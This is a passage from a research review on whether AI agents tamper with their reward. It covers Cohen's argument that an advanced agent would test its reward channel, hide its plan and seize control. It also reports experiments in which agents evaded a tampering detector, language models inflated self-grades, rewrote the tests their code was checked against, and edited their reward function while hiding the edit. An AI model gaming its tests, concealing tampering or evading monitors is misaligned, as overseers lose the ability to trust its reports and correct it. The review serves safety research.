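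De Font-Reaulx also holds that the target never changes, so the dispute is about whether reward sets the target or only gives us information about it. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation. A man could organise his whole life around holiness, for example, and we could explain his behaviour without supposing that anything is holy.

Evidentialism requires little mathematical change to the usual learning rule. The learner still updates its estimates from prediction errors, but treats each reward as a noisy measurement of basic value. In simple cases, the estimates still converge on the truth if the measurements are right on average. In De Font-Reaulx's example of measurements that are wrong on average, basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. More experience of this kind will not correct the mistake.

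## Can an agent learn what its reward refers to?

If reward is only evidence about what matters, an agent has to find out what the reward is evidence of. For Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learner, no reward could rule out the possibility that its goal is "whatever the sensor reports". Designing agents would be much easier if an agent could learn from experience alone that its reward stands for some fact about the world.

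*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent cannot learn what its reward refers to. A reward is a message about something else, its referent. When designers send a large reward because something has pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

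### A box and a camera

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The number on the box is exactly right, which rules out the usual explanation for failure, a badly chosen reward. Anything that goes wrong must go wrong between the box and the agent.

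The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- **Box hypothesis:** the reward equals the number on the box.
- **Camera hypothesis:** the reward equals the number the camera sees.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen calls these the "distal" and "proximal" models. There are others, such as a model on which the reward equals the number that travels down the wire from the camera. As long as nothing has come between the box and the lens, both hypotheses predict every past reward perfectly. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows why more data of this kind cannot help:

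new odds = old odds × (probability of the data on the box hypothesis) / (probability of the data on the camera hypothesis)

The two probabilities are equal, so the odds never change. An agent that starts out believing the box hypothesis is nine times as likely as the other will still believe so after a million rewards.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a paper marked "1" in front of the lens while the box shows 0.6. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1 because its reward arrives through the camera. Every test of this kind must come out the same way, so the agent can discover that the box hypothesis is false but never that it is true.

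Whether the test is worth running depends on how long the agent expects to benefit. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and the test takes one step, which earns nothing if the box hypothesis is true. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can leave the paper in place and earn 1 at every step. With a probability of p for the camera hypothesis and N steps to go, testing changes the agent's expected total by:

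p × 0.4 × N − (1 − p) × 0.6

For p = 0.1, the test produces a net gain on average once N reaches 14. It gains about 39 over 1,000 steps but loses 0.34 over five. After the test, the agent tries to maximise what the camera sees. Ring and Orseau's reward agent has this aim from the start, whereas this agent began by thinking that its reward was probably about the box.

### Six assumptions and their weak points

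Cohen sets out six assumptions in Hear This Idea:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks up hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth its cost.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. A test that separates the hypotheses is cheap.
5. An agent with enough ways to act could probably take over the world.
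6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to wireheading, and the last two add the familiar takeover scenario, in which the agent hides its plan until it can protect its reward channel from interference. Without the last two, people could notice the sheet of paper and switch the agent off. Cohen doubts that other, somewhat less advanced AIs could guard the agent, since it could offer them permanent control of their own rewards in return for keeping quiet.

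The third assumption fails for a chess program, as Cohen says. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess and evaluates the result. If the second theory takes 20 more bits to write down, an agent with AIXI's preference for short programs considers it about a million times less likely. By the formula above, a test would then be worthwhile only over roughly 1.6 million steps, and it is hard to see how moving pawns could test anything. But the argument is strongest for the most useful agents, because an agent that does useful work among cameras and computers already needs a detailed model of them, and the camera hypothesis adds little complexity to that model.

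The designers might teach the agent the difference by holding up fake numbers to the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen answers that a slightly longer camera hypothesis, "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", fits these lessons too. He allows that enough such lessons might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for an agent to ever consider, and he would like people to find out whether that works.

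The fourth assumption fails for short-sighted agents, because the test uses up too much of the time they care about. These agents are also less useful for long projects. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second assumption. Designers could also stop sending rewards after training and let the agent know. No test could then distinguish between the hypotheses, so an agent that gave weight to both would have reason to improve the world as well as put a 1 in front of the camera.

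Turner's view challenges the first assumption, because an agent that wants other things may never investigate where its reward comes from. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what raises the score, so it has to treat the score as information about its goal. He also finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. The game example shows that such an agent must use the score, as Turner's network with a memory does, but not that it would edit the score if it could. People also work out what earns points in a new game, and most don't want to change their score except by playing.

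Cohen's argument has another gap. The test with the sheet of paper shows an agent what determines the number it receives, but this doesn't settle what the agent's goal is. An agent that wanted to know how good the world is would take the same result as a sign that something was blocking the camera. The test changes what an agent pursues only if the agent already takes its goal to be whatever best predicts its reward. The argument is sound for planners that work this way, which are a natural design, but it doesn't establish what an agent with another aim would conclude.

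### When any reward might be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop the requirement that the agent wants the signal. They give each state of the world a true reward and an observed reward, much like the intended and observed rewards on the board of rocks and diamonds:

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

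C_s is a "corruption function" that may differ from state to state. In most states it leaves the reward unchanged. In one example where it doesn't, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower, so the observed reward there is always 1. The model covers any cause of error, so it treats the boat that circles for points the same way as a robot that hijacks its own reward.

They measure failure by regret, or how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the facts from the start. They first prove that if an agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, its worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could suffer.

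The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. Wherever the true reward in one world is r, it is 1 − r in the other, and the corruption differs in such a way that the observed rewards are identical. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both, and over t steps:

true reward in one world + true reward in the mirror world = t

Suppose a robot has 100 steps to divide between baking cakes and standing in the shower. In one world only the cakes have value, and in another only the shower does. A robot that bakes for 80 steps earns 80 in the first world and 20 in the second. If it can't tell which world it is in, the most it can guarantee is 50, by splitting its time evenly, however clever it is and however much it wants the true reward.

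Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. They therefore make the problem easier by assuming that only a limited number of states can be corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. An agent that maximises observed reward can still fail badly, as expected. More surprisingly, so can an agent that maximises expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. It cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on the observed value that seems the best sign of high true reward, and that value may come from a corrupt state. With ten risky states, two of them corrupt, its worst-case loss is 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

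An agent can earn more true reward by not always pursuing the highest observed reward. In a small gridworld, Everitt and colleagues placed goal squares with a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt square with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square, averaging an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. A "quantilising" agent, which chose at random among the squares with high observed rewards and stayed on the one it chose, averaged about the same observed reward and a true reward of up to 0.77, though its results varied greatly from run to run. It never learned which square was corrupt, but it did well because most squares with high observed rewards also had high true rewards.

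### Reports from another room

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, all reports about the shower come from a corrupted sensor, and no other report contradicts them. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive a report about another state's reward.

Three rooms are enough to show the difference. Suppose the true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall and the shower, and that the robot knows at most one room corrupts its reports. The shower does, and there the robot receives wrong reports about both the kitchen and the shower itself:

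| Where the robot is | Report on kitchen | Report on hall | Report on shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary learner receives only the reports on the diagonal, which are 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower. All three could be true, or any one could be false, so four sets of true rewards remain possible. The kitchen and the shower look equally good. With decoupled feedback, the robot can take a majority vote in each column, which gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

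In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state by observing it from a state it knows to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2q different states. If one state may be corrupt, the agent therefore needs observations from three states. Two would be enough if they agreed, but if they disagreed, the agent could not tell which was correct. The agent that treats reward as evidence failed before, but under these conditions its average regret shrinks towards zero.

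The agent can take a long time to learn what the theorem guarantees. The proof has it wander at random until it has seen every report. For three rooms, three actions and one step between any two rooms, the bound on the expected time is 972 steps. If the longest journey took ten steps on average, the same formula would give nearly four trillion steps. These upper bounds keep the proof simple, and a sensible explorer would be much faster, but they show that the theorem is about what an agent can learn eventually.

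Everitt and colleagues suggest stories as one source of such reports, since people can tell a story about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Another is a careful human evaluation that the agent receives back in the laboratory. The showering robot could also ask somebody in the kitchen whether showering is useful. These sources can fail. Stories may share the same bias, and an agent might find a place where it hears only stories that praise it. If every source is wrong in the same way, the agent again faces the problem of the mirror worlds.

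### Watching what people choose

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a person's goals from what the person does. In the cooperative version, the person and the agent act together, and the agent tries to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. Some AI safety researchers argued that such an agent could not wirehead, because it uses its observations only as evidence and gains nothing by corrupting them.

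Everitt and colleagues answer with an example that has two states, which we can picture as a study and a garage. The robot can take its owner to either room, or it can wait and let her press a button marked "study" or "garage". She prefers the study. But in the garage the robot misperceives her, and sees her press "garage" whenever she presses "study". About half the time they then end up in the study. Two explanations fit:

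- She wants the study, the robot sees her wrongly in the garage, and the "study" button works half the time.
- She wants the garage, the robot sees her correctly, and the "garage" button fails half the time.

The buttons in the study do nothing, so her behaviour there reveals no preference. If the robot assigns a higher probability to correct perception than to faulty perception, it will choose the second explanation and keep them both in the garage permanently, which gives the maximum regret.

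The argument about motives was right that the robot has no wish to deceive itself, but the robot still ends up in the corrupt room because all its evidence about her preference comes from inside that room. If the buttons also worked in the study, her choices there could correct the mistake. Human behaviour helps to the extent that it gives the agent information about a room from outside that room, but it often does this only for places the person could reach in a few steps.

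### Asking about one action while taking another

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulation in which an agent can physically disturb its feedback. The simulation stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks on the floor. Pushing one block corrupts the next reading, while pushing the other corrupts all later ones. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode.

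In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this simulation to test a form of decoupling. Their agents learn from approval, which is a supervisor's rating of an action and its long-term consequences, so they can pick the action with the best immediate rating without planning ahead. At each step, a decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

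A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for collecting an apple and 0 for shoving a block, and that shoving adds 100 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken sees 1 for the apple and 100 for the shove. Now suppose the agent shoves half the time and asks about either action independently of what it does. The extra 100 then turns up equally often for both:

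average rating of collecting the apple = 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51

average rating of shoving the block = 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50

The apple's rating is still 1 higher, so training favours it. Uesato and colleagues proved that this holds for any corruption that adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the agent asked about.

They counted an episode as tampering if the stored and observed values ever differed by more than 10:

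| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

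The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is how often an agent knocks into them by accident. The better decoupled agent matched that rate. But most of the improvement over standard learning came from approval itself, because an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to go and find the blocks. The ordinary approval agents collected apples until they happened to pass a block, then threw it or carried it around. Decoupling prevented much of this.

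When Uesato and colleagues tried the detector on a standard agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. The agent that did train against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. An action might raise only the ratings of that same action, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is good. If shoving a block added 100 only to ratings of shoving, the average rating of shoving would be 50, compared with 1 for the apple, and training would favour the shove. Training would still favour the apple if the agent shoved less than 1% of the time, because the average rating of shoving would then be below 1. They suspect something like this may explain why the method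 also worked in REALab, where their assumption does not strictly hold.

The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody had carried out, and would sometimes be wrong. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

### What breaks the tie

An agent can learn what its reward refers to from reports that reach it by other routes, but not from more reward through the same channel. This works provided that the agent knows one route to be reliable or knows a limit on how many are faulty. Its designers have to give it this knowledge. The agent can't get it from the reports, because they can look exactly the same whether they are all right or all wrong together.

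Even then, an agent of the kind Cohen describes could explain its past rewards in another way. Suppose three cameras film the magic box and the agent's reward is the number that at least two of them record. If a leaf covers one lens, the other two still determine the reward. But "the reward is the number on the box" and "the reward is whatever number most of the cameras record" fit the past equally well. To test which is right, the agent would have to put sheets of paper in front of two cameras instead of one. Extra cameras make the test harder to carry out and easier for people to notice, which may be enough in practice, but they do not give the agent evidence that the box is what matters.

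Everitt and colleagues' agent avoids this regress because its designers define its goal as the true reward and tell it that every report is about that reward. Decoupled approval avoids it because training no longer strengthens tampering and the agent never has to work out what its ratings mean. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether such an agent would still avoid tampering with its feedback in situations its training did not cover.

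## Do learning systems tamper with reward when they can?

Uesato and colleagues' standard learners moved the blocks that stored their feedback in 78% of episodes, although nobody had told them what the blocks did. A learner can therefore find its reward channel by trial and error, whereas the planner in Aslanides's maze foresaw the result. Such experiments are easy to overinterpret because the experimenter decides how much reward an agent gets for tampering. If tampering earns the most reward, an agent that learns to do it has only learned what its training rewarded. Tampering is more surprising if the agent would have earned more by doing its task, or if it tampers in a situation where it was never rewarded for doing so.

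### A reward for satisfied needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a reward that looks hard to abuse because the agent can collect only a fixed amount of it. The agent moves around an 8-by-8 board and must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/640, so the reward for a quick solution is nearly 1.

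The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. Together they make up a "drive", D, and the agent earns reward for reducing it:

D = (need to explore)² + (need to grasp)² + (need to open)²

reward for needs = D before the step − D after the step

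This extra reward is meant to help the agent reach the goal, since the key and the door are both on the way. One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but in some runs Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, taking this action is input tampering, because it changes only the reward function's input.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, at two rates of need growth. The training algorithm either did or did not rescale the advantages in each batch of experience to a standard size. Each setting had 20 runs:

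| Growth of each need per step | Advantages rescaled? | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset and 2 of 80 solved it with the reset. In a second task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset and none of 20 succeeded with it.

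The reward for needs helped as long as the agent couldn't satisfy them without effort. With rescaling, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs, at the slower growth rate, raised this to all 20 runs. Adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

### Why the reward for needs cannot exceed 0.75

At the start, each need is 0.5, so D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Write D₀ for this starting value, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on up to D_T at the end of the episode. The rewards for needs then add up to:

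(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every term in the middle appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these terms cancel. D_T is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed 0.75. The reset does not affect the proof, since it only sets the next D to zero.

Suppose the agent resets its needs on the first step and receives 0.75. If it then does nothing for 16 steps at the slower growth rate, each need climbs to 0.1 and D to 0.03, so it loses 0.03 in reward. A second reset only restores that 0.03, so the agent can never end up with more than 0.75, however often it resets.

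The limit also holds when later rewards count for less. If γ is the weight that each step of delay multiplies a reward by (0.99 in these experiments), the total becomes:

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T

Everything after D₀ is a subtraction, so the total still cannot exceed 0.75.

### The best policy tampers and still solves the task

An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75 in an episode. To measure the return from solving a task, Metoyer computed the shortest solutions for 200 layouts of each task and replayed them with the needs switched on. In the settings that had the reset, the best solution tested for each layout returned at least 1.462, nearly twice the 0.75 limit.

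Those solutions included tampering. On a smaller, simplified board, where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, that policy pressed the reset once at the slower growth rate, on the first step. At the faster rate it pressed twice, on the first step and again just before the goal, because the needs had grown back on the way. Then it finished the task. Pressing gained only 0.012 or 0.048 over the best route without it, because picking up the key and opening the door relieve the needs anyway.

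Africa and Ting's formal argument for wireheading, described below, assumes that tampering gives the maximum reward every time. Here it gives a large reward only once, so an ideal agent would take the 0.75 and then collect the reward for the goal, but the agents trained with PPO did not. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments, for an agent that can see the whole board, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 area in front of them. The limited view alone does not explain the failure, because agents with the same view usually solved the task when they had no reset.

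### What the agents learned

Metoyer warns against concluding that the agents had discovered the reset and become addicted to it. An agent that chose among its seven actions at random would press the reset on about 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps at the slower growth rate, depending on the rescaling, and on 27% or 19% at the faster rate. Their choices were still close to random overall. Entropy, a measure of how random a policy is, has a maximum of 1.946 for seven actions, and the agents with the reset had median entropies between 1.84 and 1.94. The agents without it acted much less randomly, with medians from 0.07 to 1.14.

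So the agents mainly failed to learn the task, and they matched how often they pressed the reset to how fast their needs grew. Their needs still stayed low, and in replays the agents collected 93–96% of the possible reward for needs. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and earns it most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. The remaining signal is mostly about when to press. Such an agent rarely reaches the goal, and the frequent small rewards for relief may obscure the occasional large one. Of the 80 runs with the reset, 79 reached the goal at some point in training. Of those, 77 ended in failure, and only 7 of the 77 had partly learned to reach the goal before they declined.

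In runs without the reset, some agents developed a different habit. They repeatedly picked up the key and dropped it, since each pick-up relieved a need. This is specification gaming, not tampering. With rescaling, none of 20 runs ended this way at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 did at 1/40 and 18 did at 1/30. The habit led to poor returns, averaging −0.94 at a still faster growth rate, because the agents' other two needs stayed close to the maximum. In the second task, the habit appeared early in training and then faded.

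Most of the arguments in earlier sections are about what a perfect maximiser would do. Metoyer's agents had no good reason to abandon the task and failed at it anyway, so removing the incentive does not guarantee good behaviour from a real learner. The evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and Metoyer did not test whether encouraging exploration less would have prevented the failure.

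### A price on the reset

Metoyer also charged the agent for each press, using the slower growth rate with rescaling:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On the simplified board, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. Metoyer had predicted that PPO would be slower to stop pressing, and that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task at a penalty of 0.1. All 20 solved it, although 7 still pressed about once per episode or more. At a penalty of 0.01, the agents pressed a median of 27 times per episode and lost about 0.27, well under the 0.75 available. At 0.1 per press, they would have lost 2.7 for the same presses.

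The penalty works because the designer knows exactly which action is tampering and can penalize it every time. Uesato and colleagues tried a similar approach using a detector, and their agents learned to tamper in ways it missed.

### Addiction in Snake

An earlier experiment gives weaker support to the idea that an agent can get "hooked" on reward. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) modified the game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that gives k times as much reward as a seed but makes the snake grow u times as much, and so makes it harder to steer.

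Their agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. Behzadan and colleagues call an agent addicted if it gives the fruit a higher estimate than the alternatives even though eating it leaves the snake in a worse position. They derive a condition that guarantees this on an n-by-n board with a snake of initial length L:

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L

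The right-hand side is the largest number of seeds the snake could ever eat, so the fruit must be worth more than everything the snake might lose by eating it. On the paper's 8-by-8 board, with L = 4 and γ = 0.9, k must be above 55. The paper describes one experiment as meeting the condition, but that experiment used k = 6, which gives about 5.6 on the left and 60 on the right.

Agents that trained with the fruit scored worse than agents for which the fruit had no effect. They also ate slightly more fruit than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have settled on a mediocre strategy that better exploration would have improved.

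The fruit also gave the agents no access to their reward channel. It is an object in the game whose reward the designers chose, so an agent that overeats it is at most gaming its specification. The experiment does not reproduce the theory of addiction that inspired it, either. In that theory, a drug causes a prediction error that learning can never cancel, whereas a Q-learner can come to expect the fruit's ordinary reward.

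### Models that grade themselves

Language models can have much more direct access to their reward. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer between 0 and 1. In one version of the training, that grade was the reward.

Tampering is provably the best policy under three conditions: some action always produces the maximum reward of 1, honest work produces an average reward of at most r, which is below 1, and the tampering action is always available. An agent that works honestly for one step and then tampers forever averages at most r on the first step. An agent that tampers from the start gets 1 on that step and the same rewards as the first agent afterwards, so it gains at least 1 − r. If honest work averages 0.8, each honest step loses at least 0.2. A model that sets its own reward meets these conditions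 unless its answers are always perfect, so the setup itself made tampering optimal.

The models trained for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarizing news stories in one sentence. For comparison, some models graded themselves but received a reward based on the correct answer, and others did not grade themselves. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as average grade minus average accuracy. When the models' own grades set the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The model that did not grade itself had an accuracy of about 0.20.

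Only about 0.37 of the 0.92 can be attributed to control over the reward, because models whose grades had no effect still inflated them by about 0.55 on summaries. The 0.55 may exaggerate their overconfidence, because the accuracy measure, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, models whose grades had no effect barely inflated them.

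High grades led to high rewards, so the policy-gradient update made high grades more likely, as Turner's account predicts. This could happen without the models wanting reward or understanding where it came from. The reward did not depend on the answers, so training put little pressure on the models to improve them. Mistral still kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

Correct answers are expensive to collect, so developers have practical reasons to let models judge their own work. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a risk of using one network both to write answers and to check them. The network can raise its reward by checking more leniently as well as by writing answers that the checker already scores highly, and training does not favour one route over the other. Using a separate checker removes the first route. Without a countermeasure, the shared network's score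 on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to write solutions that led its evaluator to accept wrong answers. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. As with the reports from other rooms in Everitt and colleagues' work, a small amount of information that the learner could not influence made a large difference.

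### From flattery to editing the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the best-known test of whether language models will tamper with their reward without being trained to do so. Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. In the first, the model earned reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could earn reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then tested the model on a task it had never been trained on, which gave it access to a copy of its own training code, including its reward function.

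The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those 45 it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful, without the series of tasks, never tried to edit its reward function in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate would have produced about 137 edits in that many trials, so the difference is not due to chance.

In this experiment, the model could raise its reward by tampering, although nobody had asked it to tamper or reinforced tampering. It carried over a habit of cheating from other tasks, but the researchers had created that habit by rewarding dishonesty at every earlier stage. They also told the model that it was in training and gave it a private space to plan in. Anthropic made no claim about how models would behave in realistic conditions.

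Training the model to be harmless did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training it not to flatter reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the series on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, with a philosophical version of the first task. Using the original method, they found no edits to the reward function. This is weak evidence against the earlier result. Two of the three runs ended early because the model cheated too rarely on the early tasks. The third run had 1,024 trials on the last task, and a model that tampered at the rate Anthropic found would still have about a one-in-four chance of making no edits in that many trials.

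They then collected training examples by letting the model retry after a low score. Before each retry, the model saw its reward and wrote down how it might do better. In two of three runs, models trained on these examples did edit their reward function, though very rarely. Reflection without further training never led to such an edit, but it led several models to falsify the checklist in up to 97% of runs. Those models had almost never done so on a single attempt. A low rate of cheating on single attempts can therefore badly underestimate how often a model will cheat after it has seen a few bad scores.

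In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for reward hacking, which came from two studies, as "weakly plausible". They use this term for evidence that points towards a risk but has serious limitations, so the rating doesn't mean that the risk is unlikely. The limitations they cite are the low rates of reward hacking and the lack of confirmation under natural conditions. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out more recent experiments with much higher rates.

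### Permission to rewrite the tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems and gave them permission to change the code that tested their solutions, but never suggested that they do so. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test, whether the model had solved the problem or rewritten the tests. Tampering was far easier for the models, which could rarely solve the problems.

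By the end of training with permission to rewrite the tests, Phi-4-mini did so in 99.9% of its attempts and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. When the same models were trained without permission and later given it, they rewrote the tests in only 2.5% and 1.9% of attempts. Tampering also displaced the skill that the training was supposed to teach. With permission removed, the Phi model that had learned to tamper solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the one trained without permission.

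Both models went through the same stages. They rewrote the tests in many of their first attempts, but the new tests still checked the solution, which usually failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25 training steps with little success, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that no solution could fail. Wu and Tang describe the first stage as failed hacking, but the models may just have been imitating programmers, who often write tests along with their code.

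Whatever the reason, rewriting the tests was common from the first step. Turner's argument that a learner may never try tampering does not apply here, because the models had already learned how to do it in pretraining. Whether they went back to tampering later depended on how much reward they could get by solving the problems. On easier problems, Phi kept finding correct solutions and never returned to tampering, while Llama, which solved fewer, did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models switched to tampering sooner.

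These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, probably mainly because training rewarded tampering here. Wu and Tang chose models from before this type of training became standard, so that earlier experience of it would not affect the results, but two newer models also ended up tampering in 75–79% of attempts. The results show that reinforcement can quickly build a habit of tampering, but they don't meet Turner's conditions for a reward optimizer, which require a clear choice between reward and task across varied tasks.

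Wu and Tang do not suggest that real systems usually give models such permission, and they note that withholding it is simpler than any of the remedies they tried. The most effective remedy measured a pattern of internal activity associated with taking shortcuts and reduced the reward when that pattern was strong, which lowered the rate of tampering to 24.9% for Phi and 15.1% for Llama.

### Models that nobody trained on the task

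Models can also gain from a faulty channel without any training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of old safety gridworlds into text. One was the tomato-watering game with the deceptive bucket, which Opryshko and colleagues also used. In that game, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward but 3.41 by the true measure, which Çağatan and Zhao consider consistent with exploiting the faked view. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both.

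Staying in the bucket maximizes the observed reward, at about 55, so GPT-5-mini was far from exploiting it fully. The prompts also didn't explain the goal or the reward, so a model might wander into the bucket without knowing its effect. In another game, one model appeared to accept being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown square for an object to collect. Scores alone can't show whether a model tampered with its reward or misunderstood the game.

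The largest recent check on stronger models is an audit of OWE-Bench, a set of 26 engineering tasks that take an AI agent hours to complete. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (*OWE-Bench*, 2026) ran 14 models eight times on each task, for a total of 2,912 trials. Language models read the records of every trial, and people checked every case that was counted as an exploit attempt. They found attempts to exploit the task or its grading in 38 trials (1.3%), including attempts to alter the grading, recover hidden answers and take advantage of gaps in the task's rules. Ten of the 38 involved reusing published example designs, which Cole and colleagues call the least clear-cut kind.

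Tampering with the grader never raised a score. Eight trials with other kinds of exploit did earn some reward, which the researchers then set to zero. This lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points out of 100. The attempts were not limited to weak models. Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked eighth of the 14, had the highest rate, at 5.3%.

Nobody asked the models for these exploits, but the models also had no real opportunity to tamper with the grader. It ran on a separate system with its own clean copy of the checking code, so changes a model made in its workspace could not affect it. Unlike Wu and Tang's models, these were not learning from their scores during the test, so the success or failure of an attempt could not change their habits. The audit is good evidence that isolating the grader works against the attempts these models made, but it doesn't show how often they would tamper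 with a grader they could reach.

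## Do trained models pursue what the grader rewards?

An attempt to cheat does not reveal a model's goal. The models that tried to exploit OWE-Bench may have been pursuing a high score, or they may have repeated shortcuts that had worked in training without representing a score at all. Good behaviour is just as ambiguous, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do what its developers want will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

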